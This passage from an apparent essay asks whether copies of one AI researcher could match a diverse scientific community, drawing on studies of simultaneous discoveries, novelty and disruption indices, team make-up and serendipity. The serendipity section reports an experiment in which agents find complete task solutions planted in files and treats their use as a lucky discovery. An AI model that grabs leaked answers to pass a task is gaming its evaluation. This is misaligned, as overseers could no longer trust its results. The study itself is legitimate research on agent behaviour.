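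A more serious problem is that a list of multiples leaves out the discoveries that would show dependence on an unusual person. Suppose that, besides the thousand ordinary discoveries that average one finder each, there are 10,000 strange ones that average only 0.05. By the Poisson formula, scientists would make about 488 of the strange discoveries, 476 of them exactly once. Strange discoveries would be 44% of everything scientists found, but only 12 of the 276 entries in a complete list of multiples. A historian who read the list would wrongly conclude that almost no discoveries depended on an unusual person.

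These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks discoveries are inevitable could choose others. Merton would say that many of the 476 singletons were multiples whose other finders never published. Hagstrom's survey gives him some support, because many scientists remember being beaten to a discovery. But when a discovery has only one known finder, we can't tell from the record whether someone else would have made it a month later or a century later. Multiples are good evidence that many discoveries don't depend on a particular scientist, but we can't use them to set a useful upper limit on how many do.

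### Two proofs on one day

AI systems have also begun to make simultaneous discoveries. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The problem compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, called the permanent and the determinant. Both use the products formed by multiplying together one entry from each row and column, in every possible combination. The permanent adds up all the products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. There is a fast method for computing the determinant. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that there is none for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, the number of rows.

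Both companies proved this, but their bounds differ. Anthropic proved that the number of steps is at least exp(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))), where Ω hides a constant factor, and OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power of *n* is exp(*c* log *n*), so a bound with any exponent above 1 on the logarithm outgrows it.

It is harder to say whether they took the same route. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes Anthropic's proof in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof uses a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a tool Volker Strassen developed, to split the problem into two cases. It handles one with an argument about rank, a measure of how complex an algebraic object is, and the other with diagonalization, an old technique that constructs an object to differ from every item on a list. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, another complexity theorist, Aaronson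 (2026), compared the two papers the day after their release. The techniques looked similar to him, with some difficult form of compression followed by a diagonalization, though he stressed how little he had understood so far.

A later paper, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), also describes the recent proofs together, as using quantities called "spectral prices" to limit the size of the circuits. In China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported that some of the ideas were alike and some key steps were different. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a rather excitable article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, makes the strongest claim of difference. It says that the companies followed separate routes, and notes that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and OpenAI's is 30. OpenAI's paper also covers circuits that only approximate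 the permanent, to any desired accuracy. But two proofs can differ in length and in their final bounds and still follow the same plan. Most likely, the models shared a broad strategy and carried it out differently.

That need not mean that the models think alike, because the problem may leave few routes open. Mathematicians have shown that whole families of arguments are unlikely to settle questions of this kind, and Aaronson thinks these proofs get past one such barrier by using diagonalization. Human mathematicians might have converged on diagonalization too if they had got that far. At least in this case, the models did not simply follow the most prominent human plan, geometric complexity theory, which neither proof uses. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began that programme in 2001 to attack the problem with advanced geometry and symmetry.

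It is also unclear how independent the two efforts were. According to 新智元, Anthropic's paper cites a manuscript by OpenAI. OpenAI had also published an earlier and much weaker bound on the permanent, of order *n*² log log *n*, barely more than the *n*² entries in the table. Nothing public shows that either proof builds on that result, but the two companies were at least reading some of the same literature.

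The timing is even weaker evidence. The releases came 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, but OpenAI says it had its result on 6 November, although it has offered no evidence for the date. If that is right, it had held a finished proof for more than two weeks, and the obvious explanation for the short gap is that Anthropic's release prompted OpenAI's.

These were also different models from rival companies, so the case is not a test of copies. Hall describes a closer test in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*. An MIT doctoral student and a pair of cryptographers in the University of California system each got a proof for the same problem with help from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which they used in different ways. Scientists have treated a second, independent proof as a sign that a result was within many people's reach, but two proofs from the same model may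 only show that the result was within that model's reach.

Neither company has said how long its models worked on VP ≠ VNP. A fuller record that included abandoned attempts would show whether the models had tried the same failed approaches, which would be much better evidence of similarity than one shared success. It still wouldn't show how the models choose problems, because Valiant had posed this one more than forty years earlier and complexity theorists already knew it was important.

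## Does the make-up of a research team affect how original its work is?

One way to test whether a more varied group of scientists would discover more is to compare how original the work is from research teams that differ in size, distance between members, gender or background. This is more direct than studying lists of simultaneous discoveries, which can't answer the question. If mixed teams do better because their members know different things, a single AI model that has read every field's papers might supply much of the same benefit. But mixed teams may instead do better because their members judge ideas differently, face different incentives or have no dominant leader. Or the people who join mixed teams may have been more original to begin with, in which case the mixture itself adds nothing.

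Nobody can read millions of papers and grade their originality, so most of these studies rely on scores computed from citations.

### Unusual combinations

Bibliometric novelty is a score for how unusual a paper's combination of sources is. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, computed it for 17.9 million papers. They took every pair of works in a paper's reference list, noted which two journals the works came from, and counted how often papers published that year cited those two journals together. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper gave and received, and counted again. The score for a pair of journals is

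*z* = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

Suppose papers cite two journals together 50 times, while the shuffled records average 100 times with a standard deviation of 10. The pair's *z*-score is then −5, so scientists combine the two journals much less often than expected by chance. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a *z*-score of 21.55 with *Experientia*, which was often cited alongside it, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

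Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper's many pairs with two numbers. The median *z* shows how conventional its sources are overall, and the 10th percentile shows whether it includes some unusual pairs. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years. The table gives the share of 1990s papers that became hits.

| | Some unusual pairs | Few or no unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
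| More conventional half of papers | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional half of papers | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The papers that did best mostly combined sources in conventional ways, with a few unusual pairs. Such pairs appeared in 36.1% of papers by one author, 39.8% of papers by two and 49.7% of papers by three or more. Overall, teams' sources were just as conventional as those of single authors.

These are correlations, and the cause could run in either direction. An additional author may well bring knowledge of another literature, but a scientist who already has an idea that spans two fields will also look for a co-author from the other field.

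The score also misses a lot. It uses journals as stand-ins for ideas, so a chemist who attacks an old problem in a new way but cites the usual chemistry journals looks unoriginal. It covers only published work, which leaves out most approaches that failed. And it is calculated separately for each paper, so a thousand papers could make the same unusual combination in the same year and each score well, even though together they explored only one idea. The objection to copies is mainly about such repetition, which none of the studies of team make-up measures directly.

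If teams do better because their members have read different things, copies of one model should be able to reproduce much of the advantage. A model trained on the literature of both chemistry and biology doesn't need a co-author to tell it what is in either field's journals. But it still has to choose which connections to pursue. The 15,613 journals in the study form about 122 million possible pairs, most of which are presumably not worth a scientist's time. Two people with different training would probably try different pairs, whereas copies would tend to try the same ones.

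Unusual work is hard to judge partly because its value takes time to show. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) uses a stricter measure of novelty, which counts only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together and gives more weight to pairs that were harder to make. A digest from the NBER, an American economics research organisation, reports that 11% of papers are novel by this measure and gives the example of Leo Szilard, a nuclear physicist who took his expertise into biology in the 1950s.

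Novel work was risky. In a summary for Social Science Space, Wang and colleagues report that the most novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable papers of being among the top 1% most cited in their field and year, but their citation counts varied 15% more. They were less likely than other papers to be highly cited in the first three years, and more likely from the fourth year on. According to the researchers' article for VoxEU, moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show an advantage, and the most novel papers became highly cited only in other fields. According to a summary published by the LSE, the most novel papers also appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often papers cite a journal.

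This is again a correlation, but the delay matters for an AI researcher that learns to judge ideas from people's ratings. If raters are as cautious as journal editors, training could teach every copy the same caution, whereas some human scientists ignore it when they face it.

### Outsiders and mixed teams

A scientist from another field brings different knowledge and different judgement. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, studied tens of millions of papers and patents in the life sciences, physical sciences and technology. They built a model that predicts which keywords and which cited journals will appear together. The model uses a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join many items, so it can assess a paper's whole combination instead of one pair at a time. A paper counts as surprising if the model gave its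 combination a low probability.

Surprising papers and patents were more likely to be among the 10% most cited. They typically came from scientists in one field who published a solution to a problem for readers in a distant field, and less often from teams with members from several fields.

Shi and Evans's study doesn't show that sending a random physicist into biology would produce a breakthrough. Outsiders choose which problems to bring their methods to, and many of those who fail never publish in the new field. Success may therefore reflect an unusually good match between a person and a problem, or the confidence of someone willing to change fields.

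Still, an outsider could plausibly help for two reasons. First, the outsider may know a method that the field's members have never learned. A copy of an AI researcher probably knows that method already and can search for a problem that fits it. Second, the outsider hasn't learned which questions the field considers settled or which methods it considers hopeless. A model that has read the field's textbooks has learned those opinions too. Broad knowledge may therefore replace an outsider's knowledge of methods, but not their different judgement.

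Yang and colleagues (2022) compared mixed-gender and same-gender teams of equal size across 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000, and found that the mixed teams' papers were more novel and more highly cited. An earlier and much smaller study, *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science* (Campbell, Mehtani and colleagues, 2013), looked at working groups at an American ecology centre. Papers by mixed-gender teams there received 34% more citations than papers by single-gender teams.

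Neither study assigned people to teams, so the leaders who recruit both men and women may differ from other leaders in ways that help their research. Studies of groups outside science are also inconclusive. *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* describes some studies in which mixed-gender groups were more creative, some in which they were less creative, and some in which there was no difference. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review that includes Yang and colleagues' finding, also cites a study in which the link between gender mix and performance disappeared once the researchers accounted for each member's ability. According to *The Team Science Readiness Framework for scientific research collaboration*, differences in expertise, education and experience improve a team's results, but demographic differences alone do not.

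If a mix of genders does help, the likely reasons are different experiences, different professional networks and better discussion within the group. Copies have no gender, and telling half of them to write as women would not give them the experiences of women on a human team. Differences in expertise are easier to imitate, because the model has at least read what different experts have written.

### The disruption index

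A paper can combine familiar sources and still change its field. The disruption index tries to detect this from what later authors cite. Researchers count three groups of later papers: those that cite the paper but none of its references (*N*F), those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references (*N*B), and those that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself (*N*R). The index is

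*D* = (*N*F − *N*B) / (*N*F + *N*B + *N*R).

The index runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but not its references, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references. The paper's index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper replaced the work it built on, and a negative score suggests that it developed that work further.

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) illustrate this with two famous physics papers with similar citation counts. One introduced self-organised criticality, the idea that some systems drift by themselves into a state where small events can set off large ones. Most later authors who cited it did not also cite its sources, so it scores 0.86. The other reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted decades earlier. Later authors who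 cited it nearly always cited the older work too, so it scores −0.58.

However, the index is fragile. Suppose the paper that scored 0.4 had cited one more work, a very popular laboratory method. Of the 60 later papers that cited only the original paper, 40 also cite the method, so they move from *N*F to *N*B. Another 900 papers cite the method but have nothing to do with the discovery, and these are added to *N*R. The index becomes (20 − 60)/1,000, or −0.04, although the discovery is the same.

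Tests of the disruption index against expert opinion have given mixed results. Wu and colleagues found that Nobel Prize-winning papers were, on average, among the 2% most disruptive. But in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* (2026), Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues cite other evidence that landmark papers score no higher than ordinary ones. They plan to ask thousands of immunologists to name revolutionary discoveries in their field and then check whether the papers reporting them have high scores.

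### Has science become less disruptive?

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and argued that both had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. Their result reached newspapers, congressional hearings and White House speeches. A long dispute about the data soon followed.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that a bug in plotting software had left about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents out of the published charts, though not out of the analysis. All of them had the maximum score of 1. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't record later work as citing both the paper and its references, so a single later citation gives the paper a perfect score. Holst and colleagues examined 100 papers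 and 100 patents that had perfect scores and no listed references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references, which the databases had failed to record.

Such records became rarer over time, which would make science look less disruptive even if only the quality of the databases had changed. When Holst and colleagues removed everything with a perfect score, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. Randomly shuffled citations also produced a decline much like the observed one.

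Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that their critics, Holst and colleagues, had used a worse database. Holst and colleagues took their sample of papers from SciSciNet, a free alternative to the subscription database behind most of the original study. About a fifth of the SciSciNet works that Park and colleagues could check were not research, including obituaries, book reviews and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Of the 100 papers in the critics' sample, 48 were also in the original database, which had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them.

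Park and colleagues also applied the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for works without references, to their original data. The average score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, slightly less than the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel winner's paper (0.131).

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. By then, the critique's title made a more cautious claim, that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics, told his university, VUB, that their work shows only that the earlier study is not a reliable basis for saying science is becoming less groundbreaking, not that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

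The reply makes it hard to blame missing references for the whole decline. Removing every paper with a perfect score is also a blunt test, since it would remove any that were truly disruptive. But authors now cite more works and have more to cite, and Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that this also distorts the index. After adjusting for it, they found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. An earlier version of their paper describes a separate correction for missing patent citations, after which disruption rose in several areas of information technology.

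Some decline in the score probably remains after these corrections, but its size is uncertain. Even a large decline would not show that scientists had become more alike, because longer reference lists, larger teams or harder problems could also lower the average.

### Large teams, small teams and distant colleagues

The best-known claim about team size, from Wu and colleagues, is based on the same index. They studied 42 million papers, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5%. But 8.6% of solo papers were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers by teams of ten. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work than large teams, which built on recent successes.

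This could be because different people work in small teams. In the 2017 version of *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes. They estimated that nearly two thirds of the difference remained. This comparison rules out some kinds of selection, but a scientist may still take a safe project to a large team and pursue a strange idea alone.

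They suggest that incentives are part of the explanation. A large team needs a steady flow of money and has a reputation to protect, so it prefers safer projects. Their 2017 version reports that small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. Cautious reviewers might have chosen the safer proposals, or the teams might have felt bound to do what they had promised.

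In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the finding was mostly an artefact. Large teams cite more works, and longer reference lists tend to lower the index, as in the example of the laboratory method. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. The recalculated index rose with team size.

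They also proposed a new measure, 1D, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. Across 47 million papers, the average 1D score was 0.19 for solo authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more. A randomly chosen Nobel-winning paper had a higher 1D score than an ordinary paper 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original index.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, using the Bose–Einstein condensate paper as an example. That paper reports a condensate made from sodium soon after another team made the first one from rubidium, so it clearly developed an existing discovery. In Lin, Yang and Wu's data, the original index gives it −0.55, but 1D gives it +0.61.

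The reason is arithmetical. Let *N* be the number of later papers that cite the paper in question. For one of its references, let *a* be the number of those papers that also cite the reference, and *b* the number of other papers that cite the reference alone. The score against that reference is

*d* = (*N* − 2*a*) / (*N* + *b*).

This is negative only if *a* is more than half of *N*, so a reference with fewer than *N*/2 citations of its own can never produce a negative score. Most of a famous paper's references have far fewer citations than it does, so the average is almost certain to be positive. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with a negative score on the original index, 106 had a positive 1D score. This also weakens the evidence from prizes, because prize-winning papers have many citations and will score well on a measure that tends to rise with citations, whether or not they replaced older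 work.

But Lin, Yang and Wu defend only half of the original claim, that large teams develop existing ideas. In support of it, they found that among papers with equally long reference lists, teams were more likely than solo authors to be in the bottom 5% of the original index. This doesn't show that small teams produce more of the most disruptive papers. Huang and Xie also found that the original index falls steeply until a paper has about 30 references, while Lin, Yang and Wu found no consistent trend. Huang and Xie say that their own result is not causal. For now, the evidence is too unsettled to rely much on the claim that small teams are more disruptive, or on the opposite claim.

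If small teams have an advantage because they are freer to take risks, copies could share it. A copy has no salary or career to protect, and a company could let a thousand of them work alone. The company's willingness to take risks would then matter more than the size of the teams. But the copies might still all take the same risks.

In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, later published in *Nature*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) examined 20 million papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century. They found that teams spread across cities were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place, in every field and period and at every team size. Members of remote teams were also less likely to work together on conceiving ideas and designing research. Lin, Frey and Wu link this to tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into writing.

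This study also relies on the disruption index and is also correlational. People may choose distant partners for projects that are already well defined, since those are easier to divide. If distance itself does harm, though, then varied knowledge in a team is not enough, because the members also have to combine it.

Copies might coordinate more easily than people, but they would communicate mostly in writing, like a remote team. A copy that has spent weeks on an experiment may pick up something it never thinks to write down, so the other copies would not learn it.

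### After a star scientist dies

The best evidence about causes comes from researchers' deaths, because scientists don't choose when these occur. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened in the life sciences after 452 eminent researchers died while still active. They used software that groups papers by subject, rather than by who cites whom, to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these researchers had worked. They then matched these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent researchers were still alive.

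The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose output rises by 2% after a star's death, while output in the matched subfields falls by 6% over the same years. The estimated effect is 8 percentage points, because output in the subfields that lost a star would presumably have fallen by 6% too if the star had lived. This assumption is more believable because the two groups had followed similar trends before the death.

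After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the subfield, while other scientists published more. A 2015 working paper, also by Azoulay and colleagues, put the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6%. Many of these non-collaborators were new to the subfield. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

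Few of the stars seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Fewer than 1% sat on a panel that reviewed grants for the US National Institutes of Health. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure itself deterred outsiders. Most of the newcomers entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Fewer outsiders came in where the star's collaborators formed a tight group or held positions that let them limit access to funding and journals.

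This comes much closer to showing a cause than the team comparisons do, but it concerns the effect of losing a leader, not of adding varied people. The newcomers still chose which subfields to enter, so their success partly reflects selection. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or fields that depend on huge, expensive projects, such as particle physics. Frontier AI research, with its enormous computing costs, may have more in common with particle physics than with a typical biology laboratory.

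Copies might not be deterred by a dominant scientist at all, because a copy has no career that a famous rival could damage, and its developers could train it to challenge established views. But the newcomers also brought their own sense of which research mattered. If every copy has the same research taste, the copies can steer a field as firmly as a dominant scientist would, even if none of them is afraid to disagree. The closest equivalent to a dominant scientist's death would be the release of a new model, which could change every copy's judgement at once. How much it changed would depend on how differently the developer had trained the new model.

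## How much discovery depends on chance, and could copies have the same luck?

Serendipity means finding something valuable without looking for it, or reaching it by an unplanned route. In a famous case, mould contaminated a dish in Alexander Fleming's laboratory and led him to penicillin. If much of science works like this, copies of an AI researcher could carry out their research plans perfectly and still fall behind human scientists.

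### Four kinds of lucky find

Robert Merton, the sociologist who counted simultaneous discoveries, also collected stories of lucky discoveries for decades. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) started from Merton's papers and sorted the cases by whether the researcher was trying to solve a particular problem and by which problem the discovery solved.

| Search | What the find solved | Yaqub's name for it | Example |
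|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | The intended problem, by an unplanned route | Mertonian | Vulcanised rubber |
| Targeted | A different problem | Walpolian | Viagra |
| Untargeted | A problem that already existed | Bushian | Saccharin |
| Untargeted | A problem that came up later | Stephanian | Safety glass |

Charles Goodyear had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. Pfizer was developing Viagra for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The drug did little for angina, but the trials showed that it treated erectile dysfunction.

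Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar in 1879 when he noticed his sandwich tasted oddly sweet. He went back to the laboratory, tasted everything on his worktable and found saccharin in a beaker that had boiled over. Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask in 1903 and saw that the broken pieces held together, because a chemical had dried into a film on the inside. He had no use for this until he learned flying glass was injuring people in car accidents.

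The line between targeted and untargeted research is blurry. A historian who looked only at the moment by the stove might call Goodyear's search untargeted. Fahlberg's programme belonged to a company that imported sugar, so his research may have been more targeted than it sounds. But luck doesn't require idle curiosity, since Goodyear and Pfizer each had a fixed goal. Copies with fixed goals could be lucky in the same ways.

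### How often does it happen?

A collection of stories can't show how common lucky discoveries are. Merton wrote notes in his margins to check whether his stories were true, and he was rarely satisfied that they were. Sampat and Yaqub therefore treat serendipity as "a hypothesis, not a fact".

*Measuring impact in research evaluations* (2014) reports that in 1996 Campanario examined 205 short commentaries in which scientists explained how they came to write a highly cited paper. Seventeen of them (8.3%) mentioned some kind of serendipity. The true share could be higher if scientists played down luck to look competent, or lower if they exaggerated it to tell a better story.

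Studies of research grants cover far more cases. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) measured how extra spending by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on one area of research affects patenting by companies. Reviewers score the applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off differ little in quality, so an area gets a windfall if, by chance, more of its applications fall just above the line. For each extra $10 million, companies obtained about 1.4 more patents in the same disease area and 2.2 more in others. A simpler estimate that didn't rely on windfalls gave 2.7 and 2.3. The figures are imprecise, but both methods suggest that roughly half of the resulting patents are outside the disease area that received the money.

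*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) compared the topics of research grants with those of the papers they produced. The NIH labels each grant with topics, such as a disease or a type of research. Aslan and colleagues trained software on these labels and used it to label the resulting papers, which gave them 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. In 70% of the pairs, the paper had at least one topic that the grant lacked. This fell to 58% when they merged similar topics, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", and to 55% when they also allowed for labelling errors. But only 13% of papers shared no topic with their grant, or 11% with merged topics.

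Grants that answered a targeted call from the NIH were slightly more likely than others to lead to unexpected topics. This is more evidence that researchers given an assignment can still produce surprises.

These findings don't show that half of medical research is accidental. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a study of cell division in frog embryos, which the National Cancer Institute might fund but which could also help people who study ageing. Any biologist could predict that second use. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that a topic missing from a grant's summary may not have surprised the investigators. Their 1.25 million pairs of grants and papers also include only about 716,000 different papers, so many papers had more than one grant, and a topic that looks unexpected for one grant may be what another was for.

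An accidental finding surprises the researcher who makes it, but someone may discover an unexpected use for a finding years later by deliberately searching the literature. Copies should be good at this kind of search, which doesn't require luck. For example, a model that has read about every disease can look for cancer results that bear on ageing.

Campanario's 8.3% is therefore a rough guide to how much copies could lose, but a better one than the grant studies. Even a small share could matter a lot. Yaqub counts about eight lucky finds in the chain of discoveries that led from quinine, an old malaria remedy, to the mass production of penicillin.

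### Having accidents

For an accident to become a discovery, something unplanned has to happen, and someone has to see it, recognise that it matters and be free to follow it up. Copies have an advantage at the first step because they can run so many experiments. Suppose one experiment in 100,000 produces an accident worth pursuing. A field that runs 10,000 experiments a year would average one such accident every ten years, while copies that run ten million would average a hundred every year.

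This assumes that the copies' accidents differ. Many biologists had carefully measured how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light, always under the same lighting. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco, who were less careful, sometimes left their dishes near a window, and so discovered that daylight greatly changes the result. The physicist Max Delbrück called this the principle of "limited sloppiness". A thousand copies that follow one protocol would be like the careful biologists, all repeating the same experiment under the same lighting.

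A laboratory could easily make its copies work less tidily, for example by varying settings that nobody thinks important. The biologist Salvador Luria added that untidy experiments help only if the researcher knows what was untidy about them and can trace a strange result to its cause. Copies would be good at this, since software can record every setting.

Being software also limits the kinds of accident that copies can have. This hardly matters in AI research, because most experiments run on computers anyway, and a mistyped parameter can lead to a discovery. It matters more in chemistry and medicine. Fahlberg found saccharin by tasting it. A laboratory technician noticed flies gathering around the urine of animals whose pancreas had been removed. The urine turned out to be full of sugar, which helped to reveal the organ's role in diabetes. An automated laboratory measures what its designers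 thought worth measuring, so it would probably have missed the flies.

### Seeing them

Human scientists never look at much of what their experiments produce. Barry Marshall spent months trying to grow bacteria from the stomachs of patients with gastritis, but the laboratory threw away any dish with no visible growth after 48 hours. He succeeded only when some dishes stayed in the incubator for five days over an Easter break. Copies could keep and read all the output of every computer experiment, and a later copy could go back to a result that earlier ones had ignored.

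But a researcher can miss what is odd about a result, especially when they have a particular question in mind. Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave students data on people's daily steps and body mass index that formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. They asked 119 students to test specific hypotheses and 45 simply to examine the data. The students with hypotheses were much less likely to notice the gorilla.

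The blog post *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) describes the same exercise with two AI models, ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both given the open-ended instructions. They calculated averages, drew the graph and reported a difference between men and women, but they missed the gorilla. When the blogger uploaded the graph as an image, both models said the pattern looked artificial, though neither recognised the gorilla. This was an informal test with one conversation per model, and both models are now long out of date. Still, the models had drawn the graph without looking at it, which a human analyst would be unlikely to do.

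Models can do better when someone tells them to look for something new. In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (2026), the language model Qwen 3.5 worked alongside an existing system that groups unfamiliar sensor readings from oil wells. The model identified and named new types of fault with a detection rate of 89.7%. It did badly on faults that produce ambiguous readings, and its first guess for one of these was right only 7% of the time. The researchers attribute such failures to the physics of the wells rather than to the model. If so, many copies reading the same sensors would do no better than one, and fixing the problem would require another sensor.

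### Recognising what matters

Many scientists had operated on African frogs before Michael Zasloff noticed that the animals' skin contains a substance that kills microbes. The others had the same opportunity to notice it but missed it. If every copy of an AI researcher would miss it too, adding more copies would not lead to the discovery.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether AI agents (models that can act through software tools) use a lucky find. They took sets of computer tasks and put a complete solution to each task where the agent might come across it, such as in a file named as the solution. They counted how often agents saw the solution and how often they opened or used it.

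| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | over 90% | at most 6% |

In up to half of the command-line runs, agents pursued something nobody had told them to find. At the other extreme, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw a notice that a command "returns the complete solution to this task" in 98% of its AppWorld runs, but used the command in 0.5%.

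When Engländer and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b reason for longer on the command-line tasks, its chance of using a solution it had seen rose from 18% to 46%. This fits inattention better than the idea that agents leave such files alone because using them looks like cheating. The study covered only three models, none of them among the strongest available by late 2026.

The results of repeated attempts are more encouraging for copies. One version of Cohere's Command A model used the AppWorld solution in 6.3% of single runs, but when given ten runs at the same task, it did so at least once 41.5% of the time. That is close to the 48% expected if its chance had been 6.3% on every task. Its lapses were therefore mostly random, and more copies had a fair chance of catching what the first had missed. A laboratory could show one strange result to a thousand copies, whereas only a few people saw Fleming's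 dish.

These solutions were labeled, but an important anomaly in real research usually looks like a mistake. A copy may be far less likely to take it seriously, or may never do so.

Scientists have long debated whether deep experience of a subject or openness to ideas from outside it prepares a mind to recognise a chance discovery. In *Serendipity in Science*, Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues (2023) tested both views using a change in how North American university libraries shelved journals, mostly in 1981. Journals with an organisation's name in the title had been shelved under that name, so the *Journal of the American Medical Association* was under A. The new rules moved it to J, next to journals its readers had not passed before.

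After the change, scientists became 1 to 5 percentage points more likely to cite a journal they had never cited before. On average, their papers became no more disruptive. But the scientists who had cited most widely outside their main field became about 8% more likely to publish a disruptive paper than those who had cited least widely. Scientists with the deepest experience of one field showed no gain.

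The comparison is weaker than the sample of 2.4 million papers suggests. Nahm and colleagues could confirm the date of the change at only 49 of 115 universities and assumed 1981 for the rest, so their data include few libraries that changed at a different time. They also rely on the disruption index, despite its problems. If the result holds, it is partly encouraging for copies, because a language model has read far more widely than any scientist. But Nahm and colleagues measured how widely scientists used other fields' work, not how much of it they knew, and the agents that ignored a solution in front of them did not lack knowledge. A laboratory could at least imitate the reshelving by giving each copy a few random papers to read.

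Another approach is to direct the AI towards surprising results. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that favours hypotheses whose test results change a language model's beliefs the most. The size of this change is called Bayesian surprise. It is large if an experiment raises the model's probability for a claim from 20% to 90%, and tiny if the rise is from 50% to 55%. The measure agreed with human evaluations 67% of the time, so it is only a rough guide to what people would find new.

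Copies would also tend to find the same results surprising, whereas a result that a chemist considers normal may astonish a physicist.

### Being free to follow them

Human scientists often lack the freedom to change course. A master's student named Scott reported that a secretion from the pancreas controls how the body uses sugar, years before others became known for their work on insulin. His supervisor dismissed the observation and edited the article before publication. Grants can also tie researchers to a plan. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* proposes an experiment in which funders encourage some researchers to "follow the story" and compare them with researchers on ordinary grants.

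Instructions, tools and training can restrict copies just as much. When Engländer and colleagues gave agents a dedicated tool for editing files, the agents completed more tasks but became less likely to use a solution they had seen. Training a model on a narrow set of tasks had a similar effect. Telling agents to investigate every file they found worked best, and it also gave the best results on the original command-line tasks, which contained no hidden solutions. Even with the best combination of settings, agents ignored the solution in most runs.

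*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that the problem is more fundamental, because today's agents explore by drawing actions at random. It defines a curious agent as one that predicts how its surroundings will respond, corrects those predictions as it goes, chooses actions that it expects to improve them, and keeps what it has learned after the session ends. This is a proposed definition, not an experimental result. Random exploration can produce strange results by accident, but it is less useful for working out which further experiment would explain them.

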